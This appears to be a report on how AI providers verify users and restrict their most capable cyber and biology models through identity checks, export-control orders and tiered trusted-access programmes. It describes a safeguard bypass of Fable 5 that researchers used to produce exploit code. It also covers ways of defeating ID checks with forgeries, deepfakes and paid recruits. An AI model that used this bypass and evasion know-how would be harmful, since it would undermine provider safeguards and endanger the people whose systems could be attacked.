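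Lenhard expects stricter identity checks at Anthropic and its competitors to push the abuse towards companies that build products on their models. This makes it more important for the insurer to cap its chatbot's total use, because relay operators can now make money from any unprotected chatbot they find.

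## Checking who a user is

A relay operator can buy phone numbers and payment cards in bulk, so neither shows who is behind an account. Identity verification ties an account to a real person, usually by comparing a government ID with a live photo. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out that banks and insurers have long required it for risky transactions. AI providers have only recently begun to ask for it.

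### What happens during an identity check

Suppose Anthropic asks Amina, the insurer's engineer, to verify the Claude account she uses at home. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, she needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera. Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses, collects and holds the photos.

Amina first photographs her passport. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, scans or digital IDs stored on a phone. Editing an image is much easier than altering a passport, and a copy hides security features such as holograms.

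Software then looks for signs of forgery. Checks of this kind typically compare the layout with genuine passports and test whether the printed details agree with each other. For example, the machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport contain check digits. For a birth date of August 12, 1974, written 740812, the software multiplies the digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the results and keeps the last digit of the total:

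(7 × 7) + (4 × 3) + (0 × 1) + (8 × 7) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 122, so the check digit is 2

A forger who changes one digit of the date without updating the check digit will fail this test. But the formula for the check digit is public, so the test catches only careless forgers. Most modern passports also have a chip holding data signed by the issuing country, and that data is far harder to fake. Anthropic's instructions do not mention reading the chip.

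Next, Amina may have to take a live selfie. Software checks for signs that the camera is filming a real face and not a printed photo, a mask or a video. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* said users could take the selfie with a computer's webcam, but the current version mentions only a phone. Anthropic does not explain the change, but one likely reason is that replacing the camera's picture with a fake video is easier on a computer than on a phone.

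The software then turns the selfie and the passport portrait into templates, lists of numbers that describe the geometry of a face, and calculates a similarity score. It accepts the match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more honest people whose passport photos are ten years old.

If all the tests succeed, Amina passes. If one fails, perhaps because of a blurry photo, she can try again. Retries also give impostors more chances. A forgery with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

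Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the photos. Its help page doesn't give a number of days and refers readers to the privacy policy. Users who run out of attempts can write to Anthropic, and banned users can appeal. Quick deletion protects users' privacy but can make an appeal harder to decide, because the reviewer may need to see the photos.

If Amina passes, Anthropic knows that on one occasion a person whose face resembled the portrait held a document that looked genuine. It does not know what she plans to do with Claude or who will use the account tomorrow. She could share her password, malware could copy her browser session, or a relay could add her verified account to its pool. Asking for a new selfie before risky actions would help when a person is using the account, but not when a program is running unattended.

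Forrester expects identity checks to deter hackers and make it easier to connect a user's activity. A person who has shown a passport has more to lose from breaking the rules, but both effects are an analyst's predictions rather than measured results.

### Who has to verify, and why

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI platform to check both a government ID and a live selfie. Anthropic says on its help page that it may ask for verification when someone tries to use "certain capabilities", which it does not name, or as part of routine checks on its platform.

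In June, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described a narrower requirement that applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). He may have meant only that month's change to the privacy policy. Either way, users can't predict from these descriptions whether Anthropic will ask them for a passport.

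A provider can wrongly reject far fewer honest users by checking only suspicious accounts, though it will also catch fewer impostors. Suppose a check catches 90% of impostors and, even after retries, wrongly rejects 1% of honest users. If a provider checks a million accounts and 1% belong to impostors, it rejects 9,000 impostors and 9,900 honest users. If it checks only 10,000 suspicious accounts, half of which belong to impostors, it rejects 4,500 impostors and 50 honest users. This approach works only if the provider is good at choosing which accounts to check.

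OpenAI uses verification mainly to decide who may use certain models and features. It introduced the check for organizations in April 2025, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that each ID could then verify one organization every 90 days. OpenAI now limits each person to one account or organization, according to its *API Organization Verification* page. Someone who recruited a stranger could use that person's ID about four times a year under the old rule, but now needs a different person for each extra account.

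OpenAI may also ask for business verification, which covers a company's legal name, address, activities and official registration. Anthropic has added a similar check and also asks the person completing it for photo ID. A registration number shows that a company exists but not that the person using it works there, so OpenAI may also ask for evidence of their authority to act for the company.

Passing an identity check is only one condition for access. OpenAI says that some models require separate approval, and that approval for one product does not always carry over to another. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's developer forum, a user complains that Persona accepted their ID but OpenAI still refused access without explanation.

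Claude's consumer service is only for adults. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a child. The user can then verify their age through Yoti, a separate company, which can estimate it from a selfie, read it from an ID or get it from the Yoti app.

| Check | When it applies | What the user shows | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
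| Anthropic, identity | Certain capabilities, routine checks, other safety and compliance measures | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie | More attempts, then a request for help |
| Anthropic, age | Signs that the user is under 18 | A selfie, an ID or proof from Yoti's app | The account stays disabled |
| OpenAI, identity or business | Certain products, features, models and programmes | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie, business records, or both | The user keeps any existing access |

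Yoti tells Anthropic only whether the user passed the age check, and it deletes the images as soon as the check is done. This is enough to keep children out, because Anthropic only needs to know whether the user is old enough. It would be less useful for enforcing a ban, since a banned adult's pass would look the same as anyone else's.

### Rules about location and ownership

Even a perfect identity check would not show whether someone may use Claude, because Anthropic's regional rules also depend on where people are and whom they work for. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country such as Russia or China; companies registered there and their employees in other countries; and companies in which people or organizations from those countries hold a controlling stake.

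Russian news outlets reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to ban Russian companies' staff abroad. Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's list of supported countries and found them identical. It concluded that the rule had existed since the previous year.

Anthropic introduced the ownership rule in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated, and that the companies might use Claude to develop competing models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the change could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

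Whether a company crosses Anthropic's 50% threshold can depend on how indirect ownership is counted. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Paris. Multiplying the shares gives the Shanghai company 36% of the Paris firm, which is below the threshold. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the Paris firm. Anthropic does not say in its announcement how it counts indirect ownership. It does prohibit any ownership structure that puts a company under control from an unsupported region, so the Paris firm would probably be excluded.

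The Paris firm's registration would show a French company at a French address, and many business registers do not identify the ultimate owner. A firm that honestly declared its owner might lose access, so a dishonest one might leave the owner out. Reports in July 2026 that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities suggest that Anthropic was still struggling to enforce the rule ten months after announcing it.

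### The June 2026 export-control order

Missing information about users became a much more serious problem in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of approved partners. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

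Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US order because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown.

Suppose the insurer is in Ohio and Amina is an Irish citizen. When she uses Fable 5 at home, her network address, phone number and payment card all look American. An identity check would reveal her nationality if she used a passport, but Anthropic also accepts driver's licences, which usually don't show it.

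It isn't clear whom the order covered. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) lists permanent US residents (green card holders) among those covered, but US export rules ordinarily treat them like citizens. If the order did too, Anthropic could not have excluded someone based on a foreign passport alone and would also have needed immigration records.

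Requests through the API were even harder to sort, because a customer's key does not identify the person behind each request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may have to control access through internal tools and automated agents as well as direct logins. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, called a deemed export. The insurer could perhaps have used its personnel records to block Amina, but it had no such records for the people using its public chatbot.

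The table compares the order with Anthropic's own rules.

| Rule | Fact it depends on | What the provider may know |
|---|---|---|
| Supported location | Where the user is | Network address, phone number, billing address |
| Employer | Whom the user works for | A work email address or company account |
| Ownership | Who controls the company | The customer's statements and business records |
| June 2026 order | Each user's nationality | The passport of any user who had already shown one |

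An access rule can use only facts the system has collected. If a fact is missing, the provider has to guess, let everyone in, or keep everyone out. Anthropic can guess a user's location from a network address and accept some mistakes, because it wrote the location rule itself. When it was under a government order, it could accept far fewer mistakes, and letting everyone in would have broken the order.

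Collecting the missing information would have taken a long time. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and estimated in an earlier version of its help page that an identity check typically took less than five minutes. At five minutes each, checking 100 million people would have taken more than 8 million hours of their time, even if every photo were clear and every document showed nationality. Shutting the models down and then readmitting Americans as they proved their citizenship would have been faster.

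Some reports said that Anthropic had done roughly this around June 18, requiring identity checks and restricting access by nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions published one such report but withdrew it on June 22 because it could not substantiate the claim. Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), does not mention the models returning on June 18.

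The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Fable 5 returned to users around the world, and the changes Anthropic announced did not include a nationality check.

The main technical change was a new filter. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said the new filter blocked this technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had objected to the order from the start because other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

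A ban on foreigners fit this problem poorly. An American criminal could have used the technique just as well, and the order would have cut off a Toronto hospital that was using the model to fix its software. The government may have chosen nationality because export-control law gives it power over transfers to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of that law to restrict a particular frontier model. So other providers now have a reason to work out in advance which facts about their users they could check.

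### Forged documents, synthetic faces and recruited people

A person can try to pass an identity check under a false name by forging the document, faking the face or paying a real person to take the check. Qian reports that AI tools have produced fake IDs realistic enough to pass verification on major platforms, and that criminals have used deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of a person) to pass remote face checks.

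Her report shows that such attacks can work, but not how often they work against Claude. She gives no success rates for either method, and Anthropic's help page gives no error rates. A useful test would measure forged documents and synthetic faces separately, because a system that catches nearly every fake passport might still accept a good fake video. Because a system could stop every impostor by rejecting everyone, the test would also report how many honest users were rejected.

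A user can get past an identity check by having a real person complete it for them, and better forgery detection does not prevent this. According to Qian, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete the verification. The passport is genuine and matches the live face, but someone else will use the account.

Qian's best evidence for this trade comes from Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human. Black-market sellers offered scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each. Getting past a passport check with a live selfie might cost more, because the recruit needs a valid document and has to follow instructions.

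The $30 figure still roughly indicates whom such a check would deter. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges. If each account had needed a different recruit at $30, the recruits would have cost about $720,000, or 4.5 cents per exchange. A large AI company could afford that, but a relay that can pay only $5 to $15 for an account with $100 of free credit could not afford $30 for each recruit.

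If providers check only some accounts, an attacker who controls hundreds can abandon the ones that receive a request for ID, rather than paying to get them verified, and keep using the rest. The request then removes a suspicious account much as a ban would, without the provider having to prove anything, but it does not reveal who was using the account.

The trade also harms the people it recruits, who may never have heard of Claude. Qian warns that buyers can reuse recruits' faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the recruits to deal with the legal consequences. A stricter check could add to this harm by making these identities more valuable and increasing demand for them.

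### Objections about privacy

Honest users also take a risk when they hand over their documents. Anthropic published a new privacy policy on June 8, 2026, and it took effect a month later. The changes covered only the consumer plans, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). The policy was not a response to the export-control order, which came four days after the policy was published.

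Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the list of data Anthropic may collect, which includes an image of the user's ID and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, and facial geometry templates. The policy describes providing this data as optional, but users who refuse may not get the access they wanted.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, notes that the templates may count as biometric information under state privacy laws. Illinois has one of the strictest of these laws, which requires companies to get written consent and publish a schedule for deleting the data, and allows people to sue. The laws treat this data differently because people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password.

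Developers raised the same concern when OpenAI introduced its check. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on the company's forum, predicted that someone would auction users' biometric data after a partner went bankrupt or was hacked. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* found Claude users worried that companies might store their data and use it for other purposes. According to SC Media, some critics also object to Persona itself because of its data retention policies and because Peter Thiel has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

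Anthropic replies that it does not train models on the data or share it for marketing. It says the images stay on Persona's systems in encrypted form, and that contracts limit what its partners may do with them. This arrangement would protect the images from a breach of Anthropic's servers, but not from a breach of Persona's. Persona also serves other companies, so it is an attractive target.

Anthropic also makes an exception for valid legal demands. Before a user is verified, a court might learn that the user of a certain email address had asked Claude about an illness or an employer's misconduct. After verification, Anthropic and Persona together could connect the account to a passport. Some people with good reasons for privacy, such as whistleblowers, may therefore avoid the service even if nobody misuses their data.

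Anthropic says it collects only the minimum needed to verify identity. That is easier to accept for taking the photo than for storing it long-term. To keep out banned users, a provider has to recognize them if they return, but it could probably do this with a coded record of the document number and delete the photos once the appeal period ends. Yoti's pass-or-fail answer is a better design for checking age, because Anthropic needs only one fact.

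### People the check excludes

Some honest users cannot pass the ID check. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories, and neither company accepts expired or purely digital documents. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions to the process. Staff cannot override a result by hand, and OpenAI does not give further details about individual decisions. Users who fail can keep using whatever was already available to them, which limits the harm.

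Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from Russian citizens who lost their Anthropic accounts immediately after uploading their passports. One was living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Another user appealed without success.

Anthropic's policy on supported regions does not mention citizenship, and the company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. The complaints do not prove that Anthropic bans people for having Russian passports, because users who passed the check had little reason to post about it. Some of the banned users may have broken another rule, for example by opening their accounts in Russia or working for a Russian company. Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, which is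 evidence against a general ban on citizens of unsupported countries.

But the timing of the bans suggests that the passport contributed to them. Anthropic may be treating it as a clue to where someone lives. If so, the check uses the wrong fact, since a Russian passport does not show whether its owner lives in Moscow or Auckland. Anthropic could ask for a visa or residence permit before banning such a user, although that would mean collecting more personal data.

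Users also need to know why they were banned in order to appeal. The man in Georgia received a letter saying that automated systems had found many "signals" of a violation and that staff had confirmed them, but the letter did not name the violation. The earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed opening an account from an unsupported location and being under 18 among the possible reasons for a ban. The current version mentions only violations of Anthropic's policies and terms.

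Anthropic could tell a user whether the problem was location, age or an unreadable document without revealing how it found out. The man in New Zealand would then know whether to send a clearer photo or a copy of his visa. Providers have a reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation would help a fraudster do better next time, but a fraudster would learn little from being told only the type of problem.

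## Wider permissions for vetted users

A provider that knows who its users are can run a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users models or functions withheld from everyone else. The best-documented programmes in 2026 are in cybersecurity, where approval can determine whether a model will help someone attack a computer system.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose a serious flaw in common web software becomes public. A security engineer at the insurer installs the fix and asks a model to write a working attack so she can check that the fix stops it. A criminal sends the same request, word for word, but plans to use the attack against companies that haven't installed the fix. The model can't distinguish the two users by the text of their requests, and asking about their intentions wouldn't help much, because the criminal would also say he was testing a fix.

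Suppose 1,000 people send this request, of whom 980 are defenders and 20 are criminals. A model that treats them all the same either refuses all 980 defenders or helps all 20 criminals. If the provider vets them and approves 600 defenders and, by mistake, one criminal, the model still refuses 380 defenders but helps only one criminal.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test (Fried,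 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*), so the attacking models had fewer restrictions than the victim's tools.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that OpenAI's programme had in May 2026. The last column shows how each level handled OpenAI's example, a request for a working attack on a published flaw.

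| Level | Intended work | Response to the example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | General use | Refuses, or offers a safe alternative such as a tool that finds outdated software |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Code review, malware analysis, checking fixes | Writes the attack and a vulnerable practice server to try it on |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorized penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission | Also prepares a test against a live system |

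At the middle level, the model refused to attack a live system and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead, although the request in OpenAI's example did not say who owned the system. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on having approved the right user, along with monitoring and limits on approved uses. OpenAI still blocked approved defenders from stealing credentials, hiding inside a system, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

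OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. OpenAI offered it only to defenders of critical infrastructure. In June, OpenAI released a fuller version, still only to trusted defenders.

From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login. According to OpenAI, this setting disables passwords and codes sent by email or text. Organizations could instead attest that their own single sign-on resisted phishing. In August, OpenAI tightened the rule for individuals by requiring a hardware security key, a small device that holds the private key. It first set a September 1 deadline, but later gave existing users until October 1, according to its help page.

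The same announcement, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for most defensive work, and Red gives approved users specialized models for jobs such as penetration testing. OpenAI measured how often each combination of model and access completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
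|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changed the result because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals the model learned in training. Red gives the user a model with different training. The test used only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday work such as malware analysis. The test also measured only whether the model complied and didn't check that its answers worked.

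Organizations go through a business check by Persona and then OpenAI's own review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or API projects. The administrator cannot enable them for an organization's default project. If the insurer were approved, and its public chatbot and security team used separate projects, a key stolen from the chatbot would not carry the security team's permissions.

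By the end of November, individuals could apply for Blue, but Red was open only to organizations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI reduced refusals on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for customers with Red access. Its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, required further approval and by default accepted API requests only from listed network addresses. Customers could not resell their access or build it into products for others, but OpenAI had a separate programme for partners who wanted to.

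### Project Glasswing and what replaced it

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, and promised them up to $100 million in free usage.

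On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The new members included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

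A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to organizations that already had Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Glasswing then had about 200 members, but the new ones had to meet security requirements before they could use the model. The export-control order of June 12 ended access for everyone. When the government allowed some access again on June 26, Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) described the recipients as a small group of US cybersecurity firms. Anthropic's statement also mentioned infrastructure providers.

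In October, Anthropic opened three tiers to applicants and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest one. The table shows the rules as of early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing and writing attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
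| Applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things. All tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. In April, only about 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview. By December, an independent researcher with a paid Claude plan could apply for Mythos 5.2, a more advanced model, and hope for an answer in two days.

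The public can use the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2. Users therefore no longer need approval to use Anthropic's best released model, but approval determines what it will do for them.

### Government-approved and staged releases

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. The administration had asked for the restriction, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

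In September, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but give the strongest cyber functions only to a small group of testers, including the US government. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level, because the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would also block some legitimate defensive work and might interrupt work unrelated to security.

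| Release | Who had the strongest cyber functions at first | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organizations | Newer Mythos models open to applicants in three tiers |
| Mythos 5, June | Existing Mythos users, then a small US group after the order | Replaced by Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | About 20 customers, who were the only users of the model | Available with standard safeguards; fewer refusals with Blue or Red |
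| Astra, September | A small group of testers | Available with standard safeguards; fewer refusals in organizations approved for Red |

The companies loosened all four restrictions within months, which fits their stated aim of giving defenders a head start. A defender's access can therefore depend on which week they ask. On November 21, only Red users could get reduced refusals on Astra, according to OpenAI's help page. By November 30, Blue users could get them too if their organization was approved for Red.

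### Biology programmes

Biology raises the same problem, because a question about how a virus spreads can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic said that its public Fable 5 model passed such requests to the less capable Opus 5, which made Fable unsuitable for professional biology. The company worked with the US government on a programme for life scientists, who by late November could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

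OpenAI gives vetted organizations access to its main models for biology and offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model for life sciences, through a separate route. Applicants need a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They agree to name someone responsible for insider threats and to report any suspected misuse or break-in within 24 hours. The reporting rule gives OpenAI a chance to cut off a stolen account quickly, but only if the customer notices the theft.

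Approval in one field does not carry over to another. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves biology safeguards in place, so a criminal who took over a penetration tester's account would not also get help with virology.

### Fewer accounts, each worth more

Restricting a model to fewer users gives attackers fewer accounts to steal and fewer people to deceive. But each account becomes more valuable, so attackers will put more effort into getting one.

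If a programme has *N* approved organizations, and each has a probability *q* of letting an attacker in during a year, the expected number of break-ins per year is *Nq*. With 2,000 organizations and a *q* of 0.1%, that is two a year. Cutting the list to 50 reduces it to 0.05, or one every 20 years. If attackers then try ten times as hard and raise *q* to 1%, it rises to 0.5, or one every two years.

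In this example, the smaller programme is still safer, because a list 40 times shorter leads to fewer break-ins unless each organization becomes more than 40 times as likely to suffer one. But each break-in may do more harm if the smaller programme offers a more dangerous model, and nobody has published the figures needed to compare the overall risk. A single failure can give outsiders access, as when a Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

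The number of people with access matters, as well as the number of organizations. If all 200 or so Glasswing members kept to the 25-person limit for Specialized Access, at most about 5,000 people would have it. Without a limit, an attacker could look for a careless or corrupt employee anywhere in some of the world's largest companies. In its developer console, Anthropic enforces the limit by cutting off any organization that exceeds it until the number falls.

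Both companies also require better protection for these accounts than for ordinary ones. Anthropic asks organizations applying for Red Team Access to run background checks on staff, use company-controlled devices and limit outbound network traffic. From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow static API keys, the credential that thieves most often find in public code. However, organizations mostly attest to these controls themselves, and Anthropic does not say how often it checks them.

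Deceiving the reviewers is harder than passing an ordinary identity check. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognized qualifications, and provide evidence of recent work. Paying a stranger $30 to show a passport would not meet these conditions. But a patient criminal group or an intelligence service could set up a real firm, hire qualified testers and do genuine work for a year. The qualifications show skill at breaking into systems, which good attackers also have.

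Anthropic also makes accounts less valuable by giving people the model's results without letting them write its instructions. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026), direct access carries the most risk because a user can steer the model towards harm. Anthropic's Claude Security product instead uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Someone who stole the customer's account could not use the scanner to request a working attack.

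A list of flaws in someone else's code is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the product scans code the customer owns, but does not explain in the announcement how it checks ownership. This matters most for open-source software, which anyone can copy into their own account.

### Who should choose the users?

The company that made the model is in the best position to act quickly, because it learns what the model can do before anyone else. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview weeks before the public announcement. But Anthropic chose them itself, and they included Amazon, its main cloud backer, and two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These were reasonable choices, since all three protect many customers, but early access also gave them an advantage over competitors that had to wait.

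A government may know about spies and front companies that a provider can't detect. It may also be better placed to weigh national security against a company's wish for sales. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that Anthropic had prompted the scrutiny by telling officials in Washington about Mythos's abilities, but he accepted that the warning had some truth to it.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the administration was choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her criticism fits the June preview well, because OpenAI did not name the 20 or so customers, so outsiders could not judge whether the government had chosen the defenders who most needed the model. Government control may also exclude allies. The first organizations to regain Mythos 5 were American, although Glasswing had members in many countries. OpenAI has tried to reduce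 this problem by partnering with EU institutions and with governments including those of Australia, Japan and Germany (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)).

Published criteria let applicants see what they need and challenge a decision that seems inconsistent, but criminals can read them too. Anthropic's current rules are fairly detailed, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic keeps some discretion, perhaps because criminals can read the rules. Meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

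The criteria also depend on the values of whoever writes them. Anthropic said in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it was more cautious about organizations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) includes defence and law enforcement organizations among the company's approved users. A firm that works mostly for the police might therefore get approval more easily from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

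Published criteria seem best for the lower tiers, where thousands of applicants need quick and consistent decisions. The highest tier is harder to run by checklist, and Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government. Joint review gives the reviewers better information, but applicants cannot tell how much influence the government has. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also review disputed applications, but it would need people who understood the models and did not work for the companies applying.

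### Defenders left outside

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, still a small share of that estimate.

The strongest argument for starting with so few partners is that one company's work can protect many others. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the insurer benefits as soon as it installs the update, even if it never uses Mythos. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and fixing them. Giving the model to more people would have produced more reports for maintainers who already had too many.

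This argument is weaker for software that only one organization uses. No outside vendor will look for flaws in the insurer's own claims system. A water company with two IT staff and old equipment may have the same problem, and it may also struggle to complete a long application. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security groups warned that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

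Both companies have offered help to defenders with little money. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, starting with groups such as American water companies, local governments and small banks. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. These programmes lower the cost but do not remove every restriction. A volunteer who maintains an important open-source program can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but not for the higher tiers that allow more realistic attacks.

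The companies' different policies also limit what either can achieve by being strict. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's approach as more open than Anthropic's, though still carefully controlled. Axios's *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (May 2026) cites a source who said GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. An attacker who could not get into Glasswing could therefore try to deceive OpenAI's reviewers instead.

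The case for excluding defenders also weakens as other models catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By September, Zhipu's open-weight model had already matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so denying honest defenders access to a comparable closed model no longer gave much protection.

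## What an authorized user can still do

Harmful requests can come from approved accounts because, as OWASP says of AI agents, authentication confirms identity, not intent. This is true even if nobody has stolen the insurer's key, the gateway has no bugs, and the staff who vet applicants make no mistakes. The person behind the harm may be a customer, a customer's employee, or a stranger whose text an honest user's agent reads.

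### Customers, insiders and misled agents

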